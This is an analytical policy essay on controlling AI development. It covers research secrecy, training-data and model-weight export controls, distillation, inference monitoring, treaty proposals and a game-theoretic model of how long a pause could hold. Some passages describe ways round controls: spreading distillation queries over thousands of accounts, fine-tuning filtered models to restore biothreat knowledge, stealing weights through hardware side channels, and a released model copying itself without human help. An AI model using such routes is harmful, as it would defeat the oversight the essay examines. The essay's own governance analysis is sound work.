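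Secrecy may be only part of the reason nuclear weapons have not spread widely, because a bomb also needs materials that are very hard to get. The United States treated encryption software as a military good until 1996, and over several decades it imposed hundreds of secrecy orders on patents related to cryptography. Strong encryption spread anyway because, unlike a bomb, it requires only a description of the method and an ordinary computer.

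Like an encryption algorithm, a new AI method can fit into a short paper, but training a leading model with it takes thousands of chips. Keeping AI methods secret is therefore more likely to work while training needs many chips and those chips are controlled. Once a few chips are enough, controlling AI research becomes much more like controlling encryption.

Today's US export rules are weaker than Article VIII would be. They can require a licence to share controlled technology with a foreigner, even inside the United States, but they exclude published work. A company could therefore take a method outside the rules by publishing it, whereas Article VIII would forbid publishing it.

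### What American courts might allow

Mark and Scher expect US courts to treat the classification of AI research as a prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before it happens. Courts presume such orders violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech. To justify one, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". It failed in 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

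In 1979 a federal court stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another newspaper printed similar material, so the Supreme Court never ruled on it. Mark and Scher think a ban on AI research would need hard evidence of danger, and in September 2025 they wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated that kind of destruction by AI.

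Computer code has less certain protection. In 2000 an appeals court held that source code can count as speech, but that courts should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. In 2008 another federal court upheld an indictment for exporting software that simulates nuclear reactions. A limit on running experiments would therefore probably be easier to defend than a ban on publishing or teaching the results, though Article VIII covers all three.

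No existing agency has the authority to classify AI research, so Congress would have to pass a law. Ordinary rule-making would then require two White House reviews of up to 90 days each and a comment period of 30 to 60 days, which can add up to seven or eight months. If efficiency tripled each year, the computing needed for a given capability would fall by about half in that time. Mark and Scher recommend that Congress exempt the agency from these procedures. The exemption would let the agency keep up with research but would also give scientists less chance to object to a badly drawn rule.

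### Costs to science and safety

The treaty's drafters hope the restrictions will do negligible damage outside AI, but concede that they may have to be fairly broad within the field. The drafters want a halt partly to give researchers time to work on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. Some alignment research also makes models more capable. For example, training models on human ratings of their answers began largely as alignment work and became a standard way to make chatbots more useful. The treaty allows exceptions for safety evaluations, but a researcher with a new training method would still have to convince officials that it was not capabilities research.

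Review before publication would slow the exchange of results in a field where researchers often share unfinished code. Scher thinks automated screening could be much faster than the ethics reviews medical researchers go through. That seems plausible for routine papers, but software would have the most trouble judging the most original ones.

Scher also warns that governments could use these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Bernabei and colleagues ask who the inspectors would be and how they would keep what they learned secure. They also expect companies to resist, as Apple did in 2016 when the FBI wanted help unlocking a suspected terrorist's iPhone. The FBI found another way in, so no court settled whether the government could compel such help.

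The drafters reply that continued research carries a greater risk. Barnett rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, whereas governments could lift a research ban at any time. That favours acting early if the danger is as great as the drafters believe, but lifting the ban later would not make up for the delay to patients and others who might have benefited from the research.

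## Should training data and trained models be covered?

Trained models and their training data are computer files. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Sending a copy over a one-gigabit office connection would take a little over two hours. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, by contrast, needs a building and about 10 megawatts of power.

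It is also very hard to prove that such a file no longer exists. Training a large model puts copies of the weights on many chips, and developers save more copies during the run. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Even tamper-proof logs of a whole training run would not rule out an attack that recovers the weights from physical signals the hardware gives off, and the developer is best placed to carry out such an attack. Datasets have the same problem, and parts of them usually come from sources that anyone can copy again.

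Data and weights are hard to count, so an authority that relies on counting has good reason not to control them. But anyone who obtains a model's weights can use the model without the thousands of chips needed to train it. Some data is also worth protecting, because it is rare or could help someone cause a particular kind of harm.

### Data for general ability

Most of the text that language models learn from comes from the open web, and a government can't withdraw it. Patel and Han found that better data greatly reduced the compute needed for training, but the datasets they tested were public too.

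Other data is harder to get. Developers pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write worked solutions for a model to imitate. They also build training environments, which are practice tasks that a computer can score. One might contain a faulty program and tests that the repaired version has to pass. Paying for this material leaves contracts and invoices, so an authority could probably find the larger suppliers.

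Training data would be hard to control. A company that one supplier refused to serve could hire its own experts, and a training environment is ordinary software that looks much like a programming exam. A control would raise costs and perhaps delay a follower by some months, but it wouldn't limit what the follower could build.

A rule about data, such as Scher's suggested limit on the share of computer code, is easier to enforce as a condition on training runs that inspectors already monitor. Inspectors could check the files going into a large declared run but not those going into an undeclared one, so the rule would still depend on control of the chips.

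### Hazardous biological data

Data controls look more promising against specific dangers. *Biological Data Governance in an Age of AI*, a 2026 article in *Science*, proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Most biological data would stay open. The strictest levels would cover data that could, for example, help a model learn which genetic changes make a dangerous virus spread more easily.

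Few laboratories can produce such data, so a funding agency or journal could attach conditions before anyone releases it. The scheme could do little about virus genomes that have been public for years. It would also slow some vaccine and surveillance research, which uses the same measurements.

Developers can also remove hazardous material before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents, then a small classifier model to check them. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The filtered models had much less knowledge of the hazardous subjects and did about as well as the others on unrelated tests.

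The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of biological-threat text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models whose makers had added safeguards after training. That is encouraging for openly released models, whose users can remove ordinary safeguards with little compute. But the attack would take only about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, or less than nine hours on one H100 at 40% of peak speed, and a serious group could use much more. The filtered models could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in the prompt, so filtering offers less protection when a model can search for documents.

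Abilities removed by filtering training data may be easier to restore in models trained directly on genetic sequences. The developers of Evo 2, which learns from DNA, left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. In *Open-Weight Genome Language Model Safeguards* (2025), Black, Hanke and colleagues fine-tuned the model on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. It became better at predicting virus sequences it had not seen. It also gained some ability to identify mutations that help the Covid-19 virus escape immunity, although the fine-tuning data contained no sequences from that virus. Its score on that task was only 0.6, where 0.5 is chance, so the experiment restored some of the missing ability but did not produce a useful tool for designing weapons.

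These results support filtering as a way to make one kind of misuse harder. They don't suggest that filtering could limit general capability, since the filtered language models were as good as unfiltered ones at everything else. Filtering also depends on a willing developer, because a hostile one would keep the hazardous data in, and an inspector would have to read the training set to find out.

### How distillation turns answers into data

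A developer can also get training data by generating it with a better model. In distillation, one model (the student) learns from the outputs of another (the teacher). The teacher may have needed an enormous training run and many failed attempts to solve a hard problem. The student learns to imitate the successful solution, so the student's developer benefits from compute it never owned.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) tested how much smaller models gain from training on a stronger model's outputs. DeepSeek trained smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked reasoning from R1. A model with 32 billion parameters distilled this way scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. The same base model scored 47.0% when DeepSeek instead trained it by trial and error, without R1's examples.

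Distillation takes little compute. If the 800,000 examples averaged 10,000 tokens each, the dataset would contain 8 billion tokens. Going through it twice with a 32-billion-parameter student would take:

6 × 32 billion × 8 billion × 2 = 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP

Sixteen H100s at 40% of peak speed could finish the run in under six days. It would use less than the 10^22 FLOP at which the proposed treaty would require approval. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, buying the answers would cost $80,000.

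The student needs a reasonable base model to start from, but open releases supply those. It is also likely to be weaker than its teacher, especially on problems unlike the examples it learned from. Distillation is therefore better for catching up with existing models than for producing the first model with a new ability, which makes it a problem for an export control meant to preserve a lead. Under a universal cap, distillation matters if a permitted model is already close to dangerous, or if somebody has a forbidden model and sells access to it.

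### What the laboratories alleged

In January 2025 OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen evidence of distillation that it suspected was by DeepSeek, but it did not publish the evidence. In April the US House committee on competition with China concluded in *DeepSeek Unmasked* that DeepSeek had very likely used unlawful distillation, but the committee relied partly on information from OpenAI.

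In *Detecting and Preventing Distillation Attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

| Company | Exchanges alleged |
|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |

Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms. Outsiders can't check most of this because they don't have the account records. Anthropic also used the findings to argue for export controls, which it already supported. The figures measure the traffic it attributed to each company, but not how much that traffic improved any model. DeepSeek's share was less than a fifth of the number of examples DeepSeek used to distil R1.

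DeepSeek has offered a more innocent explanation for some of the resemblance between its models and OpenAI's. It said in the version of its R1 paper published in *Nature* in September 2025 that its training data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it had not included those answers deliberately. Both explanations could be partly true. People often post chatbot answers online, so a developer can train on a rival's outputs without opening an account with that rival.

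A company that sells access to a model's answers can look for suspicious accounts, limit how much they use the model, or hide the model's intermediate reasoning. But it can't easily tell a customer collecting training data from one running a large legitimate business, and a determined customer can spread its questions over thousands of accounts. Governments could require identity checks, but honest users abroad would have to go through them too.

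### The American control on weights

The United States tried to control trained models through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule added model weights to the list of controlled goods under the number 4E091. According to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*, these would have been the first export controls on weights.

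BIS reasoned that other parts of a model, such as its architecture, were often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, whereas producing new weights took thousands of advanced chips. It also worried that a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent access to a model. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because weaker models were already available worldwide.

The control covered models trained in the United States. It also covered models trained abroad on controlled chips, wherever the developer was based. Companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries could store the weights in most other countries without a licence if they followed security rules. BIS would refuse licences for most other recipients by default.

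#### What counted towards the threshold

BIS counted fine-tuning as well as the original training run. It also covered distillation. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model (the teacher), the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data to the model's total. If the teacher's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the teacher's whole training run.

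The table shows how the main rules would have worked. The first and fourth rows are based on the assumption that no published model was as capable.

| Model | Controlled? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations | Yes | Above the threshold |
| The same model with published weights | No | BIS exempted published weights |
| A published model with another 10^25 operations of private fine-tuning | No | The extra training was within the allowance |
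| Closed, trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, 12% of them on unpublished answers from the first model | Yes | The teacher's training brought the total above 2.5 × 10^26 |
| Closed, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations but less capable than the best published model | No | A buyer could use the published model instead |

The allowance for fine-tuning a published model was at least 2.5 × 10^25 operations, more than the estimated total for training GPT-4. A company could therefore do a great deal of private work on an open model and export the result without a licence.

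The exemption in the last row meant the effective threshold could rise but not fall. Each time somebody published a stronger model, BIS would stop controlling closed models of similar ability. BIS also specified that better algorithms should not lower the number of operations used for this comparison. The exemption makes sense for a country protecting a lead, since withholding a model does little when rivals can download one of similar ability, but it would not make sense under a treaty that treated the capability itself as the danger.

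The distillation rule had large gaps too. It covered exports of the student model but didn't prohibit buying the teacher model's answers. To enforce it, BIS would have needed to know what was in the student's training data, which a company that had broken a rival's terms of service would be unlikely to disclose. The rule would also have exempted developers that publish their student models' weights, as DeepSeek does.

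#### Guarding weights abroad

The security conditions may have been the most useful part of the rule, because export licensing doesn't stop theft. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text in an archive of AI policies, companies had to keep the weights on dedicated machines, house the servers in rooms without windows, vet staff with access to the data centre and limit how fast information could leave through each connection.

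If a connection was fast enough to leak the weights within six months, the company had to limit access to a narrow interface, such as one for asking the model questions. For a one-terabyte model, the threshold is about 63 kilobytes a second. At four bytes per token, a chatbot would reach this rate with about 320 people each receiving 50 tokens a second, so almost any popular service would have needed this restriction.

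These limits were meant to stop someone from copying the weights and would do much less to prevent distillation. At the same 63 kilobytes a second, sending the 8 billion tokens in the earlier example would take only about six days. BIS placed no new restrictions on access through such interfaces because it wanted foreign customers to be able to use American models without holding the weights.

#### Repeal

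Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that the head of BIS told enforcement officials not to apply the rule in the meantime. The formal repeal came on 19 November 2026 with the rule on remote access. National Law Review and Holland & Knight confirm that BIS removed 4E091 and the provision that extended it to models trained abroad.

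BIS never enforced the control, so no evidence shows whether it would have worked. Now that it has been repealed, a company can send a closed model's weights to a server in most countries without a licence specific to weights. The export rules also no longer set special security conditions for storing weights abroad or count a teacher model's compute when another model is trained on its outputs.

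Some indirect limits remain. In May 2025 BIS warned suppliers to be alert for military or weapons uses when a data centre trains models for Chinese companies, and said that a foreign company doing such training could itself face trade restrictions. The November rule can also require a licence for chips in a foreign data centre whose customers supply models to Chinese companies. Both measures work by restricting chips or companies, so they mostly do not cover model weights that have already left the data centre.

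Leading companies still have a commercial reason to protect their weights, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce. But a company bears only part of the harm if a spy or a criminal steals a dangerous model, so it may spend less on security than a government would want. A future rule could restore the storage conditions without the worldwide licence requirement. It could also impose them inside the United States, where most large models are and where export rules don't usually apply.

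### What changes once a dangerous model exists

A limit on training is meant to stop a model from being made. If someone trains it anyway, the authorities have to stop people from running it. Barnett estimates that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 graphics chips to train but only a few to run. The world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents in the March 2026 count could form about 2,000 clusters of 10,000, or more than 1.2 million groups of 16. Most chips are in large data centres, so inspectors wouldn't have to check a million separate buildings, but a violator could run a model at a much smaller site than training it would require.

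Barnett thinks that if a developer creates a catastrophically dangerous model, the response should at least include monitoring everything the developer runs and surveillance to catch anyone smuggling out the weights. The surveillance might start too late, because someone could already have copied the weights.

His definition of "catastrophically dangerous" covers models that could cause a catastrophe directly, models that could speed up AI research enough to produce a more dangerous successor, and models that someone could modify to do either. A government using this definition might have to extend its controls to inference well before any model could cause a disaster directly. It would also have to make that decision while people still disagreed about the risk and the model was earning money.

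#### The case for covering inference

Training limits don't address two risks from models that already exist. If a model can do AI research, its owner can make progress by running it, without another large training run. If a model can help build a biological weapon, one copy may be enough to cause harm.

Inspectors could screen what people ask a model or let chips run only approved models, two of the methods suggested for a research ban. Screening would let people keep using a powerful model for ordinary purposes. A list of approved models would reveal less about users but would block harmless new models until officials had tested them.

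Large data centres are the easiest places to use either method, because operators already have records of their customers and inspectors would be there anyway to check for training. Covering these sites would prevent a dangerous model from running in millions of copies, even if a few copies still ran elsewhere. That could be valuable against harms that grow with the number of copies, such as harms from automated research, but much less so when a single answer from the model is enough to cause harm.

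#### The case against it

Most AI computing serves people who are doing nothing dangerous. Checking it all could expose medical questions, business plans and political opinions to officials.

Restricting the use of trained models could also make a treaty harder to agree on. Barnett points out that letting people keep using existing models would reduce the material losses and political opposition caused by stopping further development. Companies could still sell their services, and hospitals could keep the tools they already use. Restricting inference from the first day would guard against models that don't yet exist, but the treaty would lose much of the support it could gain by allowing these uses.

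The case against general monitoring of inference therefore seems stronger for today's permitted models, provided that governments really believe those models are safe enough to leave alone. The case weakens quickly if they are wrong, because methods for checking inference would take time to develop, and it would be too late to start once a dangerous model had appeared.

The choice is simpler for an export control, which can limit a rival's capacity for inference by limiting the rival's access to chips, without anyone examining prompts. It would need to cover access to models only if the exporter also wanted to stop the rival from using, or learning from, models that run on the exporter's chips.

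### Openly released models

When BIS exempted published weights in January 2025, it knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It judged that open release did more good than harm for the time being. It reasoned that small research groups could study model safety and build defences, and that small companies could adapt models to uses, such as foreign-language translation, that need expertise the leading developers lack.

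These benefits depend on the same freedom to copy and modify that makes a release irreversible. If a developer shares weights with a few partners, the authorities may be able to stop the weights from spreading further, although they could never be sure they had succeeded. After thousands of people have downloaded a model, there are too many holders to negotiate with.

An authority that wants to prevent such a release must act before publication. It could require developers to test a model for specific dangers, or to filter the training data as in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments. A test can miss an ability that later fine-tuning brings out, so a passed test is less reassuring for an open model than for a closed one, which the developer can still withdraw. But a ban on all open releases would also cover thousands of small models that add little to what people can already do.

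The hardest case would be a released model that could obtain computing power and copy itself to new machines without human help. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers shutting down the global internet to stop such a model, or setting off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics on the ground. Even those measures might fail, since some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

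## How do existing proposals combine these items, and what must be covered first?

A government that covers one of these items has to decide about the others too. A limit on training achieves little if nobody records where new chips go, and a chip register does nothing about a dangerous model that people have already downloaded. Four 2025 proposals for international agreements combine the items in different ways.

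*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the treaty drafted at MIRI, would halt the most advanced AI development, possibly for decades. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls governments could use to stop large training runs temporarily. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would license large projects and ban only the very largest.

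The table converts processing speeds into the equivalent number of H100s running at their peak 16-bit speed. The column for Miotti and colleagues and most of the column for Aguirre follow Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison.

| | Draft treaty | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Miotti and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned training | Above 10^24 FLOP | Above a limit that experts would set | Above 10^27 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
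| Training that needs approval | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Runs that outlast the chips' licences | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^25 FLOP |
| Chips held together | At most 16 H100s outside monitored sites | A cap on links between chips, with no figure | Licence above 100 H100s, ban above 10,000 | Licence above 1,000 H100s |
| Installed chips | Find them and move them to monitored sites | Add licensing through firmware or secure modules | Register them and search for hidden ones | Register them |
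| New chips | Track them and halt untracked fabs | Track them and cap production | No production tracking | Track them |
| Research | Restricted | Not restricted | No monitoring of researchers | No monitoring of researchers |
| Models | Existing ones stay in use | Locked to approved chips until officials release them | Licence for changes that add capability | At most 100,000 H100s to run a model |

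Koopmanschap and Barten list a ban above 10^25 FLOP for the Pause Button, but Al Ramiah and colleagues mention that figure only as one that other proposals often cite. They would have a panel of experts set the limit and revise it whenever a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. They also mention satellites and energy monitoring as ways to find unauthorised clusters, but don't explain how either would work.

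### Why the limits differ by a factor of 1,000

The treaty is meant to stop progress, and it sets a low limit on training compute because nobody knows how much a dangerous model needs. It would forbid anyone to train another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP). According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it would also ban more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a finished model.

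Miotti et al. and Aguirre would let progress continue under licence. A training run like GPT-4's, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, would need approval, but even the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would be too small for their ban to apply. Officials would make most of the important decisions case by case, and the regime would depend on their ability to tell which runs are dangerous.

Better algorithms would gradually erase the difference. If efficiency triples each year, then in 6.3 years a run of 10^24 FLOP will achieve what takes 10^27 FLOP today. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, that will happen in three years. Without limits on research, the strictest of the four proposals would eventually allow what the licensing schemes now ban.

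In Miotti and colleagues' scheme, the limit on speed matters more than the limit on total compute. The largest cluster it allows, 10,000 H100s, could complete only about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year.

Aguirre considers more closely how developers might get around the compute count. His total for a model includes any fine-tuning, and for a distilled model it also includes the training of the larger model that supplied the examples. The repealed American rule on model weights counted the larger model's training only under certain conditions. But Aguirre leaves out discarded trial models, so a developer could use far more than 10^27 FLOP to find the best training method.

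The Pause Button relies most heavily on the hardware itself. In model locking, chips would encrypt the weights during training, and nobody could run the model elsewhere until an oversight body released the key. This would hinder theft and hasty release, but the developer could still misuse the model on its own chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues estimate that model locking needs one to five years of research. They think firmware licensing could be ready within a year, but rate its tamper resistance as low. Production quotas would need no new technology, and the paper cites the US Drug Enforcement Administration's quotas for controlled medicines as a precedent.

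### Studies that leave the threshold open

The other four works that Koopmanschap and Barten compared are studies of verification. One of them, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025), covers inspectors, cameras, measurements on and around the chips, re-runs of declared work, a register of chip locations, production tracking, satellites and informants. It does not include a production cap, export controls or approval before training.

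These studies assume that governments have agreed what to prohibit and how much compute the prohibited activity needs. Whether the methods work can depend on the compute threshold chosen, because smaller sites are much harder to find. Of the four studies, only Scher and Thiergart's includes monitoring of where researchers work. The other three proposals can succeed only while chips remain the main obstacle to building a dangerous model.

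### Which losses can governments reverse?

A government that isn't ready for any of these agreements might still want to be able to join one later. Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose that ability and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

| Barnett's judgement | Losses |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI and inference scaling; the creation of a dangerous model; its release; the release of a model that can spread by itself |
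| Difficult | Losing track of installed chips; losing track of new production; distributed training; failed research limits; dependence on AI; a less favourable balance of power between countries |
| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; refusal to accept inspectors; lack of deterrence |

Hidden chips are still physical objects, so a government that changed its mind could hand them over. Barnett thinks the loss might be permanent in practice if chips had spread among many owners. Nobody can withdraw a published method or prove that every copy of a model is gone.

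A reversible loss can cause a permanent one. A government might refuse inspectors for two years and then admit them, but they would be too late if someone had trained a dangerous model in the meantime. The ratings are one researcher's judgements, but the contrast between chips and files is hard to dispute.

Barnett recommends five early steps:

1. Find existing stocks of AI chips, act against smuggling and require location reporting in the next generation of chips. Steer small buyers towards renting, so that the chips stay in large data centres.
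2. Keep chip production concentrated by controlling exports of the machines that make chips.
3. Pay for research on monitoring chips in use, or require chipmakers to do it.
4. Make developers report their models' capabilities, their chip stocks and any incidents, and protect whistleblowers.
5. Begin exchanging information with other governments, above all between the United States and China, on matters such as the locations of major data centres.

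He describes the cost as "relatively small" but gives no figures. The description seems fair for reporting and research, which need staff and budgets but don't stop anyone from building anything. It is less convincing for the first two steps. A university that can only rent chips loses some independence, and export controls on machines reduce their makers' sales. Those controls also encourage China to build its own supply chain, which would eventually defeat the purpose of the second step.

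None of the five steps restricts research or the release of models, which Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse. A government could learn from reports that a dangerous model was close, but officials would still need the power to stop it. A government that took only these steps would preserve its ability to control chips, but the compute needed for a dangerous model would keep falling.

### How long could a pause hold?

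When two rivals agree to pause, each has to worry that the other will resume in secret. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how much time a country would have to respond if the other did. The scenario comes from the AI Futures Project, which has proposed that the United States and China pause in 2035 and restart in 2040.

The model has two players, a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader's methods. In the base example, copying supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it slows down as it gets closer and needs 12 months to catch up. The treaty's drafters are more pessimistic and think a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused without China.

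#### Why the time to respond shrinks

In a joint pause, both countries stop improving their models but keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months but that, because of diminishing returns, research capacity doubles only every year. The gap between the two countries' models stays the same, but a follower that starts cheating later has more chips and catches up sooner. A secret programme needs 12 months to catch up if it starts at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it starts after a year and 5.7 months if it starts after two.

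Monitoring therefore has to detect cheating faster as the pause goes on, which costs more. Gan gives each outcome a value for each country:

- 3.2 for cheating without an answer from the other side;
- 2.5 for a pause that both sides keep, before the cost of monitoring;
- 1.0 for a race;
- 0.6 for waiting while the other side advances.

If inspectors discover the cheating in time, the other country restarts and both are back in a race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32%, because its expected payoff is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5. That chance of discovery removes the incentive to cheat but offers limited protection, since a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

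A pause is worth 1.5 more than a race to each country (2.5 − 1.0), so neither will pay more than that for monitoring. In the base example, monitoring costs each country 27 times the average number of discoveries a month that it would make if the other side were cheating. The shortest response time at which monitoring is both effective and affordable is:

27 × 0.383 ÷ 1.5 = 6.9 months

The figure 0.383 is the natural logarithm of 2.2 ÷ 1.5, where 2.2 is the gain from successful cheating and 1.5 is the gain from cooperation, both measured against a race. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9 of the pause. After that, at least one country would rather race than pay for enough monitoring.

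#### What changes the date

| Change to the base example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never starts |
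| A secret programme by the leader also speeds up as compute grows | 12.4 |

Joint safety research makes the pause safer. In the example, it cuts the chance of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8% and raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes cheating less tempting and countries willing to pay more for monitoring, so a response time of 5.4 months is enough.

Halving the cost of monitoring reduces the necessary response time to 3.4 months. In this case, the model stops applying at month 31.8 of the planned 36-month pause, because a country that cheated from then on would not have time to catch up before both countries restarted anyway. This does not mean that cooperation breaks down at that point.

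Gan chose the values of the outcomes and the cost of monitoring as illustrations, so the dates are not forecasts. The example also treats the follower as the winner once it passes the leader's paused models, though in Gan's simulation a leader that waited all 36 months would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The dates also depend on how dangerous a race is. With the scenario's estimate of an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than race in response to cheating, so its threat to restart isn't credible. Cooperation then holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

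Gan's general result is more useful than his dates. Growing compute makes a pause harder to keep even if nobody cheats, which is a reason to limit chip production from the start. Gan takes the growth of compute as given and doesn't test a production cap. But in his equations, the follower's catch-up time shrinks only because its research capacity grows. A cap that stopped this growth would therefore remove the problem, if it also covered factories in the follower's own country. A cap that slowed the growth would only delay it.

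Even with a cap, both countries would keep the chips they already had. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that a country could leave the proposed treaty and quickly start training AI. If members dismantled their chips and chip factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more, giving other countries much longer to intervene. The proposal keeps the chips so that people can go on using today's AI, and relies on verification and enforcement to deal with the shorter warning time.

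### The case for waiting or covering less

Each month of a halt would delay possible benefits, such as new medicines. The drafters accept that their treaty would mean giving up useful capabilities, hurting industry and financial markets, and ending the American lead. Existing models would stay available, which would limit the loss at first, but the loss would grow as the halt went on.

Waiting could also improve controls. Governments might learn which capabilities are dangerous, and engineers might develop cheaper ways to monitor chips. In Gan's example, halving the cost of monitoring helps a pause more than joint safety research does. Some researchers also hope to use AI systems to work out how to make later systems safe. If that works, a short pause at the right moment might be enough. The drafters reply that early systems may be unable to solve the problem or may be untrustworthy.

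Waiting is risky because nobody knows when to stop waiting. Barnett argues that governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. This uncertainty is a good reason to start early with steps that are cheap and easy to undo, such as a register of large clusters, but a much weaker reason for a long halt, because the danger could still be far off.

A narrower scope would avoid some of the drawbacks. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats a threshold below the scale of the leading models as the most cautious choice, but warns that it may create unnecessary burdens. It gives 10^24 FLOP as an example, the level at which the draft treaty would ban training altogether. A limit at or above the scale of today's largest runs would affect only a handful of companies and would not require a search for small clusters, at least until better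 algorithms made it necessary to lower the limit.

Controls also give power to whoever runs them. Only the United States and China would sit on the treaty's Executive Council at first, so other countries would have little say over limits on their own research. Barnett advises steering small buyers towards renting, which would strengthen the few companies that own most of the world's AI chips. The treaty's drafters reply that a race would concentrate power far more, in perhaps one to ten people, but this is true only if superintelligence obeys its owners.

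The controls could also outlast the danger. The drafters would lift the halt once conditions were no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest requiring a record of solved safety problems over several years, a consensus that the methods work and strong protection against misuse. Governments could add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. Any member that benefited from the halt could argue that one of these conditions remained unmet. An expiry date would force governments to justify renewal, but anyone planning to evade the controls would also know how long to wait.

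Political support is weak. In 2025 the drafters wrote that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt, and in August 2026 Barnett still thought world leaders were unlikely to accept intrusive inspections. AI companies will probably lobby against restraint, and public opposition to it may grow as more people rely on AI.

The drafters therefore suggest adopting their treaty in stages, beginning with transparency and measures to build trust, as past arms-control agreements did. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a chip register and identity checks on large cloud customers could begin as voluntary schemes. In Aguirre's example, the American government would first ask companies to stop any run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The request would also cover foreign companies that do business in the United States or use chips made there.

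Introducing controls in stages lets governments test the methods before depending on them, and each stage can be useful even if the next never happens. But voluntary schemes record only the chips that owners are willing to declare, and other owners would have time to hide theirs. Registering chips at the factory, before they reach buyers, would make them much harder to hide.
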